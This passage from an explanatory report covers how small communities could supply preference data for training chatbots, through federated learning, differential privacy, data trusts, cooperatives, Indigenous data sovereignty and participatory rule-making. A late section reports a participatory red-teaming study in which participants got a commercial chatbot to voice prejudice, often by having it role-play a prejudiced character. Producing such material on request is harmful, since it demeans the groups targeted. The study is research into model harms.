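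Secure aggregation also conflicts with the rules meant to help small groups. The minimum rule depends on which group has the lowest score, and adaptive weighting depends on each group's history, but the server can read only the overall total. One solution is to aggregate within each group. For example, fifty members could score an answer on their phones, and the server could read only the group's total.

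Such a total can still reveal individual views if everyone agrees. *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the European Data Protection Board, includes the example of a manager who sees only the combined results of a staff survey. If the whole team took part and nobody gave a score above three out of five, the manager knows that every member is critical. Similarly, if all 50 members reject an answer, the total reveals each member's view to anyone who knows who took part.

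Differential privacy can fix this. Each phone adds a small random amount to its answer before masking it, and together these amounts make up the noise that a trusted party would have added. The result would be as accurate as a trusted party's, but nobody would have to collect the true answers. This works only if enough phones stay connected and follow the procedure. The server may still see which phones joined, and for a group of trans people that alone could reveal who they are.

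### Do updates count as personal data?

European regulators don't treat updates as anonymous by default. The EDPS report recommends deciding case by case, based on whether anyone could use what the holders exchange to extract information about a person in the training data. In Britain, RTAU, a government unit for responsible technology, advises organisations in *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024) to assess what an attacker could learn from a single holder's update. If the risk is real, it recommends combining federated learning with other protections.

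The EDPB draft, which the Board adopted for consultation in July 2026, follows the Court of Justice in judging separately for each party whether data is personal. For the developer, that depends on what it could find out by means it is reasonably likely to use. Those means could include a membership inference attack, which would reveal a person's diagnosis if the data holder were a rare-disease organisation.

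Hiring the developer as a contractor would not help, because updates that are personal data for the organisation would then be personal data for the developer too. The organisation may also have to disclose the arrangement. The Court of Justice held in 2025 that when an organisation collects data from people, it must tell them who will receive it, even if the recipient can't identify them. If updates are personal data, a hospital that relies on Article 4a of the AI Act may also be unable to send them, since the article forbids giving other parties access.

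The draft suggests testing whether an inference depends on one person by comparing results produced with and without that person's records. Differential privacy limits this difference. Without such a guarantee, an organisation has to rely on simulated attacks, and Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) warn in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* that a failed attack may only mean the test was too weak. This is especially hard to rule out for a small group. If an attack fails against all 50 members, its true success rate could still be about 6%, even if the attempts are independent.

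Brännvall and colleagues also cite a Swedish case involving two care providers. In 2023, the country's data protection authority examined the providers' use of federated learning and could not rule out that each might gain access to the other's personal data.

### What a holder needs, and whether anyone has tried it

A holder needs hardware and someone to run it. *PluralLLM* required every holder to take part in all 1,300 rounds and used a 7-billion-parameter language model to turn the survey questions and answers into numbers. At the usual precision, that model needs about 14 gigabytes of memory, which is manageable for a hospital but too much for most phones. Full updates to a 2-billion-parameter model would be about 4 gigabytes each, so over 100 rounds a holder would send 400 gigabytes and receive as much again. Training only a small added part of the model makes the updates much smaller,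 and returning scores instead avoids sending updates at all. Even so, *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (2026) finds that existing federated methods for preferences often require a lot of computation and communication.

The holder also has to protect the records. If they stay at a clinic, a thief can't steal everyone's data from one central store, but the clinic may have weaker security than a large developer. According to the EDPS report, people who take part with their own devices generally lack the expertise and resources to secure them. A community organisation with two employees may have the same problem, unless someone else runs the system for it.

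Federated learning works outside the laboratory. Hospitals have used it to train a model on brain tumours without pooling their patients' data, and companies have used it on phones to improve speech recognition. But none of the federated preference studies described here deployed it with a protected population. Srewa and colleagues simulated all the data holders on their own machines. Their results show how a server might combine preferences, but not whether people with a rare disease would trust the arrangement enough to join.

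## Who should hold a community's preference data?

Suppose 50 people with a rare disease compare a chatbot's answers, and their patient organisation adds enough noise to hide each person's choices. The developer can still learn that about nine in ten of them want help keeping the illness from an employer. The developer needs to know this to serve them better, but an employer who learned it too could assume that anyone who seemed to have the disease was probably hiding it, even if they never took part.

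Differential privacy does not prevent this, because the finding would be almost the same without any one of the 50 volunteers. Declining to volunteer gives no protection either. The volunteers' comparisons may even make other members easier to find, because they show how members usually choose. Someone must know that to infer membership from a rater's choices.

In the early 1990s, members of the Havasupai, a small Native American nation at the Grand Canyon, gave blood to Arizona State University, believing it was for diabetes research. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration, and the migration research contradicted the nation's account of its origins. In 2010 the university paid $700,000 to 41 members and returned the remaining samples. Removing the donors' names would not have prevented the harm to the Havasupai, because the conclusions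 were about them as a people.

If one member's data can expose the others, there is a good argument that the others should have some say over its use. But a community body could then stop members from doing what they like with their own answers. Someone who has left a small religion may want chatbots to talk frankly about leaving, and the religion's elders may want to keep that person's answers out of any dataset. Almost anything people reveal about their own lives also reveals something about others like them, and few of us would let a church veto a former member's memoir for that reason.

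A community's control over a pooled dataset is easier to defend than its control over each member's answers. An employer can learn what share of patients hide their illness from 5,000 labelled comparisons, but not from one patient's memoir. A community body could therefore decide who may use the pool while leaving members free to rate answers for anyone they choose. However, a developer whom the body turns away can still recruit members one by one. An Indigenous nation has a stronger claim to control what individuals share, because its own laws may determine who is entitled to pass on ceremonial knowledge.

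### How would a data trust work?

In a legal trust, trustees manage something for the benefit of other people. *Bottom-up data Trusts* (Delacroix and Lawrence, 2019) applies this arrangement to data. People would pool their legal rights over their data, such as the rights to see it, move it and have it erased, and independent trustees would exercise those rights for them.

Patients in the rare-disease group would start by signing a document that sets out the trust's purposes and how it chooses trustees. The trustees would negotiate with developers, refuse any use that conflicts with those purposes, and arrange for members to compare answers. They would not need to store the comparisons. Delacroix and Lawrence allow for trusts that hire someone else to run the servers, and for trusts that leave members' data where it is. The second kind would suit federated learning.

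The trustees would owe the beneficiaries undivided loyalty, which is a stricter duty than reasonable care. If a beneficiary sues, the trustees have to show that they acted properly, and a court can enforce the trust. Trustees may take a fee but may not otherwise profit from the trust. Some scholars have proposed making technology companies the guardians of their users' data, but Delacroix and Lawrence argue that a company can't both be loyal to its users and maximise profits for its shareholders. They compare such a company to a doctor who earns a commission on the drugs she prescribes.

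A data trust can benefit people who didn't supply the data. Delacroix and Lawrence suggest that someone could place their genetic data in a trust for their children's benefit, because a person's genome also reveals things about their relatives. A patients' trust could name everyone with the disease as a beneficiary. Its trustees would then have to consider harm to patients who never joined, which individual consent forms don't require anyone to do. This is probably the best legal answer to group harm, though it remains untested for preference data.

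A licence would let a developer use the comparisons without owning them. It could name the model and the purpose, set an end date, and forbid the developer to resell the data or use it to identify or target members. It should also give the trust the right to audit the finished model. To do this, the trust would have to keep a few dozen members' comparisons out of the training data.

A small population's data trust would probably have little income. If 200 members each made 50 comparisons, at two minutes per comparison and $50 an hour, their pay would come to about $17,000. Even if the developer paid double that, only $17,000 would be left for trustees, lawyers, security and insurance. Delacroix and Lawrence ask whether the public should fund trustees, much as it funds doctors in many countries. A small population's trust would almost certainly need public funding or a grant.

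Members who dislike the trustees' decisions could leave and take their data to another trust. Delacroix and Lawrence rely on this competition to keep trusts responsive, but a small population may have only one trust. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI collectively, notes that beneficiaries' influence depends on whether they can instruct the trustee or can only leave. A small group's trust should therefore let members vote on important licences. Leaving can also be complicated when one record concerns two people, such as a parent's question about a sick child.

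The law gives trustees less power than a data trust requires. The Data Trusts Initiative, a research programme, concluded from a 2021 workshop that a trust depends on people having rights over their data, and that these rights vary by country. The GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit to complain to a regulator or go to court for them, but the article that allows this doesn't mention access, portability or erasure. Delacroix and Lawrence think national laws could extend it.

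They also worry that only people who already understand data would join a trust. As a solution, they consider assigning a default trust to anyone who doesn't choose another. That can't work for trans people or a small religious minority, because someone would first have to identify them. Even a voluntary trust has to keep a list of contributors, which would be dangerous if it leaked.

### Trusts and their alternatives in practice

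| Arrangement | Who decides how the data is used | Who receives any payment |
|---|---|---|
| Data trust | Trustees with a legal duty to the beneficiaries | The trust, for its beneficiaries or purposes |
| Data cooperative | The members, usually with one vote each | The cooperative |
| EU data altruism organisation | Each donor, by consenting to a purpose | Nobody, beyond costs |
| Indigenous governance | The nation or a body acting for it | Whoever the nation decides |

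None of the organisations described here is known to have supplied preference comparisons to an AI developer. A private contract could exist, but there is no public example, so the evidence comes from trusts and similar bodies that handle other kinds of data.

Complete data trusts are rare. For *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (2021), the Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute surveyed 45 people who ran or studied data trust projects. The projects performed many of a trust's functions but had difficulty performing all of them. In Britain, the Open Data Institute ran pilots in 2019 for wildlife recordings, food waste, and parking and energy data in Greenwich, according to the legal news service Out-Law. Three more pilots followed in 2022. The University of Cambridge's *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* (2023) lists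 them as trusts for the fishing town of Brixham, a study of children born in Scotland, and general practice records. The Scottish team was still asking what a trust could offer health research in a July 2023 report, listed on its *Research Outputs* page at the University of Warwick.

Worker Info Exchange has had more success through legal action. It helps gig workers request the data that platforms hold about them, then pools the data to pursue their common interests. Its founders had earlier won a case against Uber in the UK Supreme Court (Powar, Janssen and colleagues, 2025, *From policy to practice in data governance and responsible data stewardship*). A group with a legal claim against a developer might use the same approach, but most people who dislike a chatbot's answers have no such claim.

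Cooperatives have a longer record. MIDATA, a Swiss non-profit cooperative founded in 2015, lets people store health data in encrypted accounts and decide which research projects may use it. MIDATA's *My Data* quotes a February 2026 *New York Times* article by Zoë Hitzig, who recommends MIDATA as a model for putting AI users' data under independent control. Members set policy at a general assembly and elect an ethics board that reviews researchers' requests. People can have an account without joining the cooperative, and MIDATA's *Frequently asked questions* says they have the same rights over their own data as members, though they have no vote. MIDATA doesn't pay for data, a policy its co-founder Ernst Hafen defended to the innovation foundation Nesta, and it reinvests any surplus in its services. A June 2026 company listing shows it as still active.

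Driver's Seat, an American cooperative, has had a harder time. According to Axios's *Attempting to reform gig work via co-ops* (2021), it gave gig drivers a free app to track their hours and earnings, and sold combined data to local governments. The Platform Co-op Directory now lists it as having ten members and being in a phase of "reflection and introspection", with funding as its challenge. A few thousand comparisons from people with a rare disease would be harder to sell than drivers' hours and earnings, which are obviously useful to a city planning its transport.

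*Reimagining health services provision for neglected groups* argues that marginalised groups could use cooperatives to correct their absence from health research. Salus Coop, a non-profit in Barcelona, has pursued a similar aim, and Guanyabens presented it in *SALUSCOOP* (2020) at a European conference on rare diseases. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* points out that cooperatives rarely have the computing power to use their data themselves. They therefore still need a developer. Voting also favours the majority within the group. If most members of a patients' cooperative are parents, they can outvote the adult patients, whereas trustees would have to treat both fairly.

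The EU's Data Governance Act offers another option: non-profits can register as data altruism organisations, which collect data that people give for purposes such as medical research or better public services. Donors must give explicit and specific consent, which they can revoke (Spanish government portal datos.gob.es, 2026). Donors can be compensated only for their costs (Government of Spain, *Data Altruism Organisations*). Austria's register requires the organisation to be legally independent of any profit-making body (USP, *Registration of a data altruism organisation in the Austrian register*).

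These rules would suit a project that tests how chatbots treat trans people and publishes the results. They would be less suitable for improving a company's product, which may not count as a purpose of general interest, and they would rule out paying raters for their time. DATALOG, a registered organisation in Barcelona, lets researchers work on real data in a protected environment but doesn't let them take it away. Other holders could do the same, so that a developer could test a reward model on a group's comparisons without taking the data away.

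### Indigenous data sovereignty

Indigenous data sovereignty starts from a nation's right to govern its own affairs rather than from individuals' rights over their records. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) in 2019 to complement rules that encourage researchers to share data as widely as possible. First Nations in Canada have a more concrete set called OCAP, for ownership, control, access and possession. Under OCAP, a First Nation collectively owns information about its community, decides how others collect and use it, and has access to it wherever it is held. Possession means that the nation or a body it trusts physically holds the data, so that the nation can enforce the other three principles.

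Neither set of principles legally binds AI developers, so a nation has to rely on holding the data and on the contracts it signs. Te Hiku Media, a charity in New Zealand, has tried both. It began in 1990 as part of a network of Māori radio stations and belongs to five *iwi*, or tribal nations, in the far north (RNZ, 2024). In 2018, about 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of Māori speech for it in ten days, and in 2019 the government awarded it NZ$13 million for a language platform (Scoop, *Te Hiku Media*).

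Te Hiku Media publishes tools such as the transcription service Kaituhi under its *Kaitiakitanga License*, which is based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. The licence forbids anyone to use Kaituhi to build Māori datasets or language models. It is also, by its own terms, a work in progress that will change as Te Hiku sees fit. Te Hiku gives priority to requests from Indigenous communities and their supporters, according to its page *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License*. Te Hiku is under similar limits when it uses other people's recordings. The terms that RNZ announced for a set of archive recordings in 2024 forbid financial gain and any reuse beyond what the parties agreed. They also require a check on whether using the recordings improves how the transcription tools handle dialects and old names. A community could ask a chatbot developer for the same kind of audit.

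The licence gives limited protection. B2B News' *Treasury put Treaty obligations on the balance sheet* cites a 2024 report that New Zealand law cannot protect Te Hiku's database. A licence also can't bind a company that gets Māori speech elsewhere. OpenAI trained its speech recognition system, Whisper, partly on Māori audio from the web, and Te Hiku objected. Preference comparisons are easier to guard than a language because they don't exist until someone asks people to make them, so a nation that commissions its own can control every copy from the start.

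Most small populations can't adopt this model unchanged. Trans people and people with a rare disease have no government or customary law of their own to settle who holds their data, so a trust or cooperative has to create that authority among its members. Possession is the easiest part to adopt, since any group with a secure server and someone to run it can keep its own comparisons.

### What can a trust enforce after training?

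When members withdraw their consent under the GDPR, earlier uses of their data remain lawful. The developer must stop using the comparisons and normally has to delete them, unless it has another legal ground for keeping them. Delacroix and Lawrence point out that the right to erasure has exceptions, including one for research that deletion would seriously impair. Deleting the comparisons also doesn't change models already trained on them.

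| Where the comparisons have had an effect | How to remove it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Stored files | Delete them, including backups | Copies that others hold |
| Reward model | Train it again without them | Answers it has already scored |
| Language model | Go back to the version before preference training and repeat that stage | Later models that learned from its answers |
| A model anyone can download | Replace the official version | Every copy already downloaded |

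Repeating only the last stages of training can take much less computing than training the model from scratch. OpenAI reported that the reinforcement learning for its largest InstructGPT model took about 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for the original training of GPT-3. Developers now use a much larger share of their computing for post-training, so the difference would be smaller today. A group's data is easiest to remove if the group has its own reward model, as in some of the methods described earlier, because the developer can delete that model and repeat only the reinforcement learning.

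Researchers have also developed quicker methods, known as machine unlearning, which adjust a trained model to behave as if it had never seen certain data. These methods often suppress what the model learned from the data without fully removing it, and further training can bring it back, so a trust should not accept them as equivalent to retraining.

Differential privacy handles one person's withdrawal well but a group's badly. If training protects each person at an epsilon of 1, little of any one person's influence is left to remove. But the data of $k$ people who leave together may have made the resulting model up to $e^{k}$ times as likely as it would have been without their data, leaving $\delta$ aside. That factor is about 22,000 for ten people, and for 50 it is so large that the guarantee is meaningless. A trust that wants the option of withdrawing the whole group's data therefore needs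 the developer to agree to retrain without it.

A trust with the power to withdraw a community's data may not want to use it. Suppose an assistant learned from trans members' comparisons not to reveal users' histories in letters to employers. If the trust forced the developer to remove those comparisons, trans users would lose that protection, while most other customers would notice nothing. Withdrawal is therefore a weak threat against a developer for whom the group is 0.1% of the market. It makes more sense as a response to serious misuse, such as selling the comparisons to an advertiser.

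A trust would also struggle to verify that a developer had removed the data. It could add to the data 20 pairs of equally good answers on trivial subjects, choose each "preferred" answer by tossing a coin, and later check which answers the reward model scores higher. A model that wasn't trained on the pairs would match 17 or more of the coin tosses only about 0.13% of the time, so that many matches would be strong evidence that the model was trained on the data. Fewer matches would prove little, because 20 comparisons among thousands may have no measurable effect on the model.

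Contracts can fill some of these gaps. The developer could agree to leave withdrawn comparisons out of its next model, retire the old one by a fixed date, impose the same terms on anyone who receives the data, and pay an agreed sum for a breach. But somebody has to monitor compliance. Powar and colleagues found that data intermediaries, a category that includes trusts, have few technical means of controlling what recipients do. Open Humans, a platform through which people with a health condition can donate data, relies on manual oversight and legal compliance once it has approved a project. Device Analyzer, which collected data from phones for researchers and has since shut down, relied on contracts between institutions, and the paperwork limited how much sensitive data it could share.

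A trust has more power if it never hands over the comparisons. It could use its own reward model to score answers from a developer's model, as in some federated systems, for as long as the contract lasts. Developers need new scores for each new model, so a trust that is unhappy with one model can refuse to score answers for the next. The contract would have to forbid the developer from saving the scores and using them to train an imitation of the reward model.

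### Does Article 4a leave room for a trust?

When a developer processes sensitive data under Article 4a of the AI Act to correct bias, other parties may not access that data, and an independent trust is clearly another party. This isn't a problem if members explicitly consent to the trust passing their comparisons to a named developer, because the developer can then rely on that consent instead of Article 4a. The trust can keep its own copy of the data and inspect how the developer uses the copy it receives.

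A trust is much less suitable when the developer gathers the data itself. If a chat service uses Article 4a to label some of its users as trans and examine their comparisons, it can't give a trust custody of those records or let the trust's auditors read them. The trust could still test the finished model with its members' answers, provided nobody can extract the users' records from the model. A developer that uses both kinds of data should store them separately, or the trust may lose its right to inspect even the data it supplied.

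A trust can't normally use the exception itself, since it covers only those who provide or deploy AI systems. A patient organisation that runs a chatbot for its members would qualify as a deployer. It could use their health data to find out where the chatbot serves them badly, but could not send those records to the company best able to fix the model. The organisation would have to describe the fault in general terms, write new examples that don't reveal anyone's health information, or ask the members for their consent.

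## What is gained by asking a community directly?

In participatory elicitation, researchers work with members of a community to find out what they want from a model and why. This takes much more of each person's time than a preference comparison, but it can work with far fewer people, and the developer never has to see who said what. For example, a patient organisation that can't send its members' records to a developer can still send a rule its members have agreed on.

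### From a meeting to a rule

Suppose a developer wants to know how a chat assistant should treat a user's gender history when it drafts letters. The work has six steps:

1. A trans support organisation invites its members, so the developer never holds a list of names.
2. The organisers collect cases, such as cover letters that mention a former name, and drop those with obvious answers.
3. About 20 members discuss the cases in small groups with a moderator and explain their choices.
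4. The organisers turn the members' reasons into rules, and the members correct the wording.
5. The developer uses the rules to train a model, or turns the cases into a test.
6. The organisers show the members the model's new letters and the developer's reasons for rejecting any rule.

Ziems and colleagues recommend identifying the people most affected early and involving them throughout, including people who never use the model themselves.

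*STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind carried out the middle steps. The researchers held eight online focus groups in the United States with 44 people, who took part as women or as Latino, African American or Southeast Asian people. Before the sessions, four experts listed common kinds of abuse against these groups. The researchers then used a language model to generate conversations on those themes and chose ambiguous ones for discussion. In one, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship, and the chatbot replies that after five years in industry the user is "no longer considered underprivileged".

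Participants rated each conversation privately, discussed it and rated it again. In the first of each community's two sessions, the moderator asked which themes were missing, and the researchers added these to the second. Two researchers then turned participants' objections into rules. For example, a complaint that an answer sounded judgemental and mean became a rule against being rude or judgemental towards the user. They merged similar rules, leaving 38, and compared these with the published rules for three developers' models. The table shows how the rules divide between five of the ten categories they used.

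| Type of rule | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 | STELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid harm | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% | 10.6% |
| Be honest | 15.9% | 20.8% | 0% | 10.6% |
| Be helpful | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 19.1% |
| Be impartial | 0% | 4.2% | 0% | 21.3% |
| Be humble | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% | 12.8% |

The participants in STELA wanted a chatbot that explains context, admits uncertainty and doesn't treat one culture as the norm. Few of the rules were about harm, but this is less informative because the researchers had deliberately left out the most toxic conversations. They didn't train a model on the rules, so STELA shows that communities ask for different things but not that a model can learn these preferences from the rules.

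### Why one rule can be worth hundreds of comparisons

Suppose 20 trans people each compare ten pairs of documents, which gives the developer 200 comparisons. Whether a document should mention a former name might depend on whether the user asked for it, whether the recipient needs it to match records, and whether the recipient already knows it. Those three conditions make eight situations, or 40 across five kinds of document such as cover letters and visa applications, so the developer has an average of five comparisons for each. The two documents in a pair will often differ in length and tone as well, and the developer can't tell from a click which difference mattered.

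If the same 20 people talk for 90 minutes instead, they might agree on this rule: "Leave out a user's former name and gender history unless the user asks to include them. If the recipient needs the old name to match records, ask the user first." The rule covers all 40 situations. It also shows that length and tone don't matter, and neither does whether the recipient already knows the user's former name or gender history.

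The developer can then write thousands of prompts, have a language model choose between answers according to the rule, and train on those choices, as in constitutional AI. None of these comparisons comes from a member's record. But this works only if the language model applies the rule correctly, so members should judge a few dozen new documents as a check. Comparisons still work better than rules for preferences that people find hard to put into words, such as how warm a letter should sound.

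A rule can also protect knowledge that a comparison would expose. Before anyone can compare two answers about a restricted ceremony, someone has to write one that contains the restricted details. An Indigenous nation can instead name the ceremony and ask that a model not describe it. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) uses the term "productive non-recognition" for a similar choice, in which a community prefers that a system not recognise or record certain speech.

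Rules aren't automatically anonymous, and they lack the mathematical guarantee of differential privacy. For example, an exception for people who transitioned while serving in a particular town's police force would probably identify the participant who suggested it. The organisers should reword any exception that fits only one or two people.

### Has public input changed a deployed model?

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, report that participants cast 38,252 votes. After removing duplicates and unusable suggestions, the researchers had 275 statements. They sorted the participants into opinion groups by how they had voted and gave each statement $s$ a score:

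$$\text{score}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

The formula multiplies the shares of each opinion group that agree with a statement, so strong opposition from any one group is enough to exclude it. There were two groups, and a statement needed a score of about 0.72, which takes roughly 85% agreement in both. The researchers then reworded the passing statements for training. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

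"Collective Constitutional AI" compares two models that differed only in their constitutions, one written by the public and one by Anthropic. The public's model showed less bias on all nine dimensions of a test that checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. The two models scored within half a percentage point of each other on language and maths.

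One of the public's principles was that responses should be understanding of disabled people and accessible to them, which Anthropic's own list didn't specifically cover. According to Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), the company added a version of this principle to Claude 3's constitution, which reduced stereotyping. This is the clearest example here of public input changing a deployed model. The size of the principle's effect is harder to judge from the original experiment because it changed the whole constitution at once. Huang and colleagues also had no direct way to measure whether a model followed a particular principle, a problem that *C3AI* (2025) still described as open.

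In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a document that explains the reasons behind its guidance. The company says it sought feedback on the document from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, but its announcement doesn't mention a public vote or consultation with communities.

OpenAI has also used public input to change the Model Spec, its written rules for how its models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive prompts and explained their choices. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time, and the researchers used the disagreements to propose changes. OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched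 what they had meant.

Neither project was designed to find what a small population wants. A group making up 0.1% of the population would have about one member among each project's participants, and OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared. Anthropic's scoring protects a minority only if the software detects it as an opinion group, and both of the groups it found had hundreds of members. Suppose someone had proposed the rule about gender history, and 70% of each opinion group had agreed while most of the others skipped it because they had never thought about the issue. The rule would have scored 0.49 and failed, even if every trans participant had voted for it. The disability principle succeeded because most non-disabled people supported it too. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) similarly objects that the process is a kind of majority rule.

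### When members test the model

*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) describes a Microsoft project that began with five online workshops with more than 100 disabled people, followed by working sessions that produced a list of 12 types of harm. Disabled contributors could veto any type that wasn't meaningful to the people it was supposed to protect. The team then wrote 175 prompts and put them to models from Meta, xAI and Microsoft. Two annotators from a panel of four with experience of disability judged each of the 525 answers, and a fifth person settled disagreements.

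Annotators judged 23.6% of the answers harmful. Many of the prompts were deliberate provocations, but even everyday questions led to a harmful answer about one time in seven. For example, a blind person who asks how to cook an egg may be told to check it by touching the hot pan. Two automatic filters for offensive content caught only 1% and 2% of the harmful answers. This isn't surprising, since the filters were designed to detect a different kind of harm, but a developer who relied on them would miss nearly all the harmful answers the annotators found.

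There is less evidence that the annotators had to be disabled. The person who settled disagreements, an experienced red-teamer without lived experience of disability, judged 40% of the disputed answers harmful. The two original annotators' combined rate on these answers was 50% by definition, since one of them had called each answer harmful and the other had not. The difference is small and depends on one person's judgement. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026) found that disabled participants agreed with GPT-4o's comments on ableist language as much as with those of trained members of the disability community, and preferred the AI's. But it is easier to recognise an insulting phrase than to realise that a cooking tip is dangerous to someone who can't see.

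Red-teaming is more demanding for members, because they have to provoke the abuse themselves. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, who face prejudice in hiring and marriage. Each spent about 45 minutes trying to make a commercial chatbot express that prejudice, and the participants judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful. One participant, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a certain area usually want tutors from prestigious universities. This participant asked the chatbot to play a parent who interviews a tutor from a regional university and then disparages the tutor to a friend.

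These attacks drew on experiences that an outsider might not think of, but the study had no comparison group of outsiders. In nearly half of the attempts, participants told the chatbot to play a prejudiced character, so the success rate measures how readily a chatbot will produce such material on request, not how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

The participants' distress rose sharply during the task, and afterwards they thought others saw their group less favourably. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend further support. However, participants' individual self-esteem didn't change significantly, and 14 said they would have liked more time. The researchers had excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, and they monitored participants for distress and offered counselling afterwards. Trans people or patients who do this work should have at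 least the same protection.

Neither study retrained a model, and neither concerned a small population, since about 16% of the world's people have a significant disability. Work with smaller groups is at an earlier stage. *Towards participatory speech dataset curation* (2026), for instance, provides guidelines for collecting queer people's speech with their community, but does not yet provide a dataset. None of the projects described here recruited a patient group or an Indigenous nation.

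### Who speaks for the group?

Twenty volunteers can't settle what a whole community wants. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* argues that raters have the authority to decide for others only if they are a random or representative sample and the developer has agreed to be bound by their decisions. Volunteers from a support organisation don't meet that standard, so a developer should treat what they say as evidence. That can be enough to expose a harm the developer had missed, but not to resolve a disagreement within the community.

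Members often disagree. The DisaBench annotators agreed most about physical danger and stereotyping, but they agreed barely more often than chance about whether an answer was pitying. Through discussion, members can sometimes find an answer that both sides accept. For example, some people prefer "autistic person" and others "person with autism". If raters divide evenly, a reward model learns no preference and the assistant picks a term more or less at random. People who talk it over may well agree that the assistant should use whichever term the user does.

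Where no such rule exists, the organisers should record both views and roughly how many people held each. STELA's method makes this difficult because a rule went into the final list if either researcher derived it from the discussion. The list therefore doesn't show whether one person or everyone supported a rule.

A more serious problem is that volunteers may differ from people who stay hidden. Microsoft recruited its workshop participants through an employee network, which presumably missed people without a job and those who had not told their employer about a disability. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026), which infers a community's norms from the posts it accepts, concedes that members who stay silent or leave provide no signal, even though the resulting model affects them. Where a dialect community has no advocacy group, *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (2026) suggests finding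 representative speakers through fieldwork. Fieldwork could reach people outside the usual organisations, but a researcher asking around for trans people in a small town might expose those who are hiding.

Suppose a quarter of trans users are open about being trans, and all the volunteers come from that quarter. If 80% of the open users want an assistant to remember their gender history but only 20% of the others do, support will be 80% among the volunteers but 35% among all trans users. Recruiting more volunteers of the same kind won't correct this. The moderator can ask how each rule would affect someone who has told nobody, and the organisation can let people answer anonymously in writing. The developer should leave the memory off by default even if most volunteers want it on, because an open user can turn it on in a moment, while a disclosure about a hidden user can't be undone.

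### Pay, and the duty to respond

STELA paid its 44 participants $75 an hour, or $6,600 in total. The South Korean red-teamers received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, or $15 to $19 an hour, for work that many of them found upsetting. Moderators, experts and researchers cost extra, but participants' pay is small compared with the $500,000 that developers spend on a small contract for comparisons, so developers have little excuse for paying participants badly.

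Getting anyone to act on what participants say is harder. Kirk and colleagues describe participation in their own PRISM project as thin, although participants chose what to talk about. OpenAI weighed the public's preferences against its safety policy and product changes already under way, and Microsoft's contributors could veto the types of harm but not the models. Bergman and colleagues themselves warn that participation can be extractive, meaning that a community's effort mainly benefits the developer.

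Developers have good reasons to keep the final decision. A rule that suits one group may endanger another, and a developer usually knows more about how people misuse its model. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes repeated public drafting for national AI models, using Denmark as its example, and acknowledges the common fear that public participation could produce bad rules. But a developer can keep a veto and still promise to answer every proposed rule in writing by a fixed date. A data trust could make that promise a condition of its licence.

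### Can a tiny group's discussion stay confidential?

Participants in STELA used two letters instead of their names, but their faces were visible on video, and the researchers recorded and transcribed the sessions. That much anonymity may be adequate for 12 women recruited from across the United States. In a community of 200 adults, the participants would probably recognise one another, and a single anecdote in a transcript could identify the speaker to anyone who knew them.

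Microsoft was more cautious. Its team collected no data on individual workshop participants and plans to publish the prompts and the models' answers without the annotators' judgements. But outsiders therefore can't check whether the 12 types of harm reflect what participants said. In STELA, outside experts checked the rules against participants' own words.

The members of a tiny group can check the rules themselves. The support organisation could take notes without recording anyone, keep the notes until the members have approved the rules, and then destroy them. It can't stop participants from repeating what they heard, so anyone who doesn't want other members to know they took part needs a way to answer in writing.

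### Do ratings record real preferences?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many ratings don't record a preference, because people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. They compared ratings that the same person had given to very similar material on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, 20% of these pairs differed by at least 15 points, as did 36% in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. One PRISM participant scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

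In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. In 18.6% of cases, removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful.

This shows that majority labels can depend heavily on whom a developer counts as reliable, but it doesn't show that the new labels are more accurate. Someone who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, so part of the 13-point gap may come from people who call almost everything harmful. The PRISM results may also have another explanation, because participants often rated several replies side by side, and the same greeting may look good beside one set and dull beside another. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

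A developer should be especially careful about removing raters from a small population, because there are so few of them. Demographic traits explained little of the raters' inconsistency, which gives no reason to think that members of small groups are less reliable than others. They may be more reliable on some subjects. For example, most trans people have probably thought about what an employer should know, whereas many people on a general panel will be considering the question for the first time.

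Deliberation can reveal that raters understand the same word differently, which consistency checks miss. One rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean comforting. Both would pass a consistency check, and a developer would mistake their different readings for different preferences. The misunderstanding becomes clear when people explain their choices, as they did in STELA.

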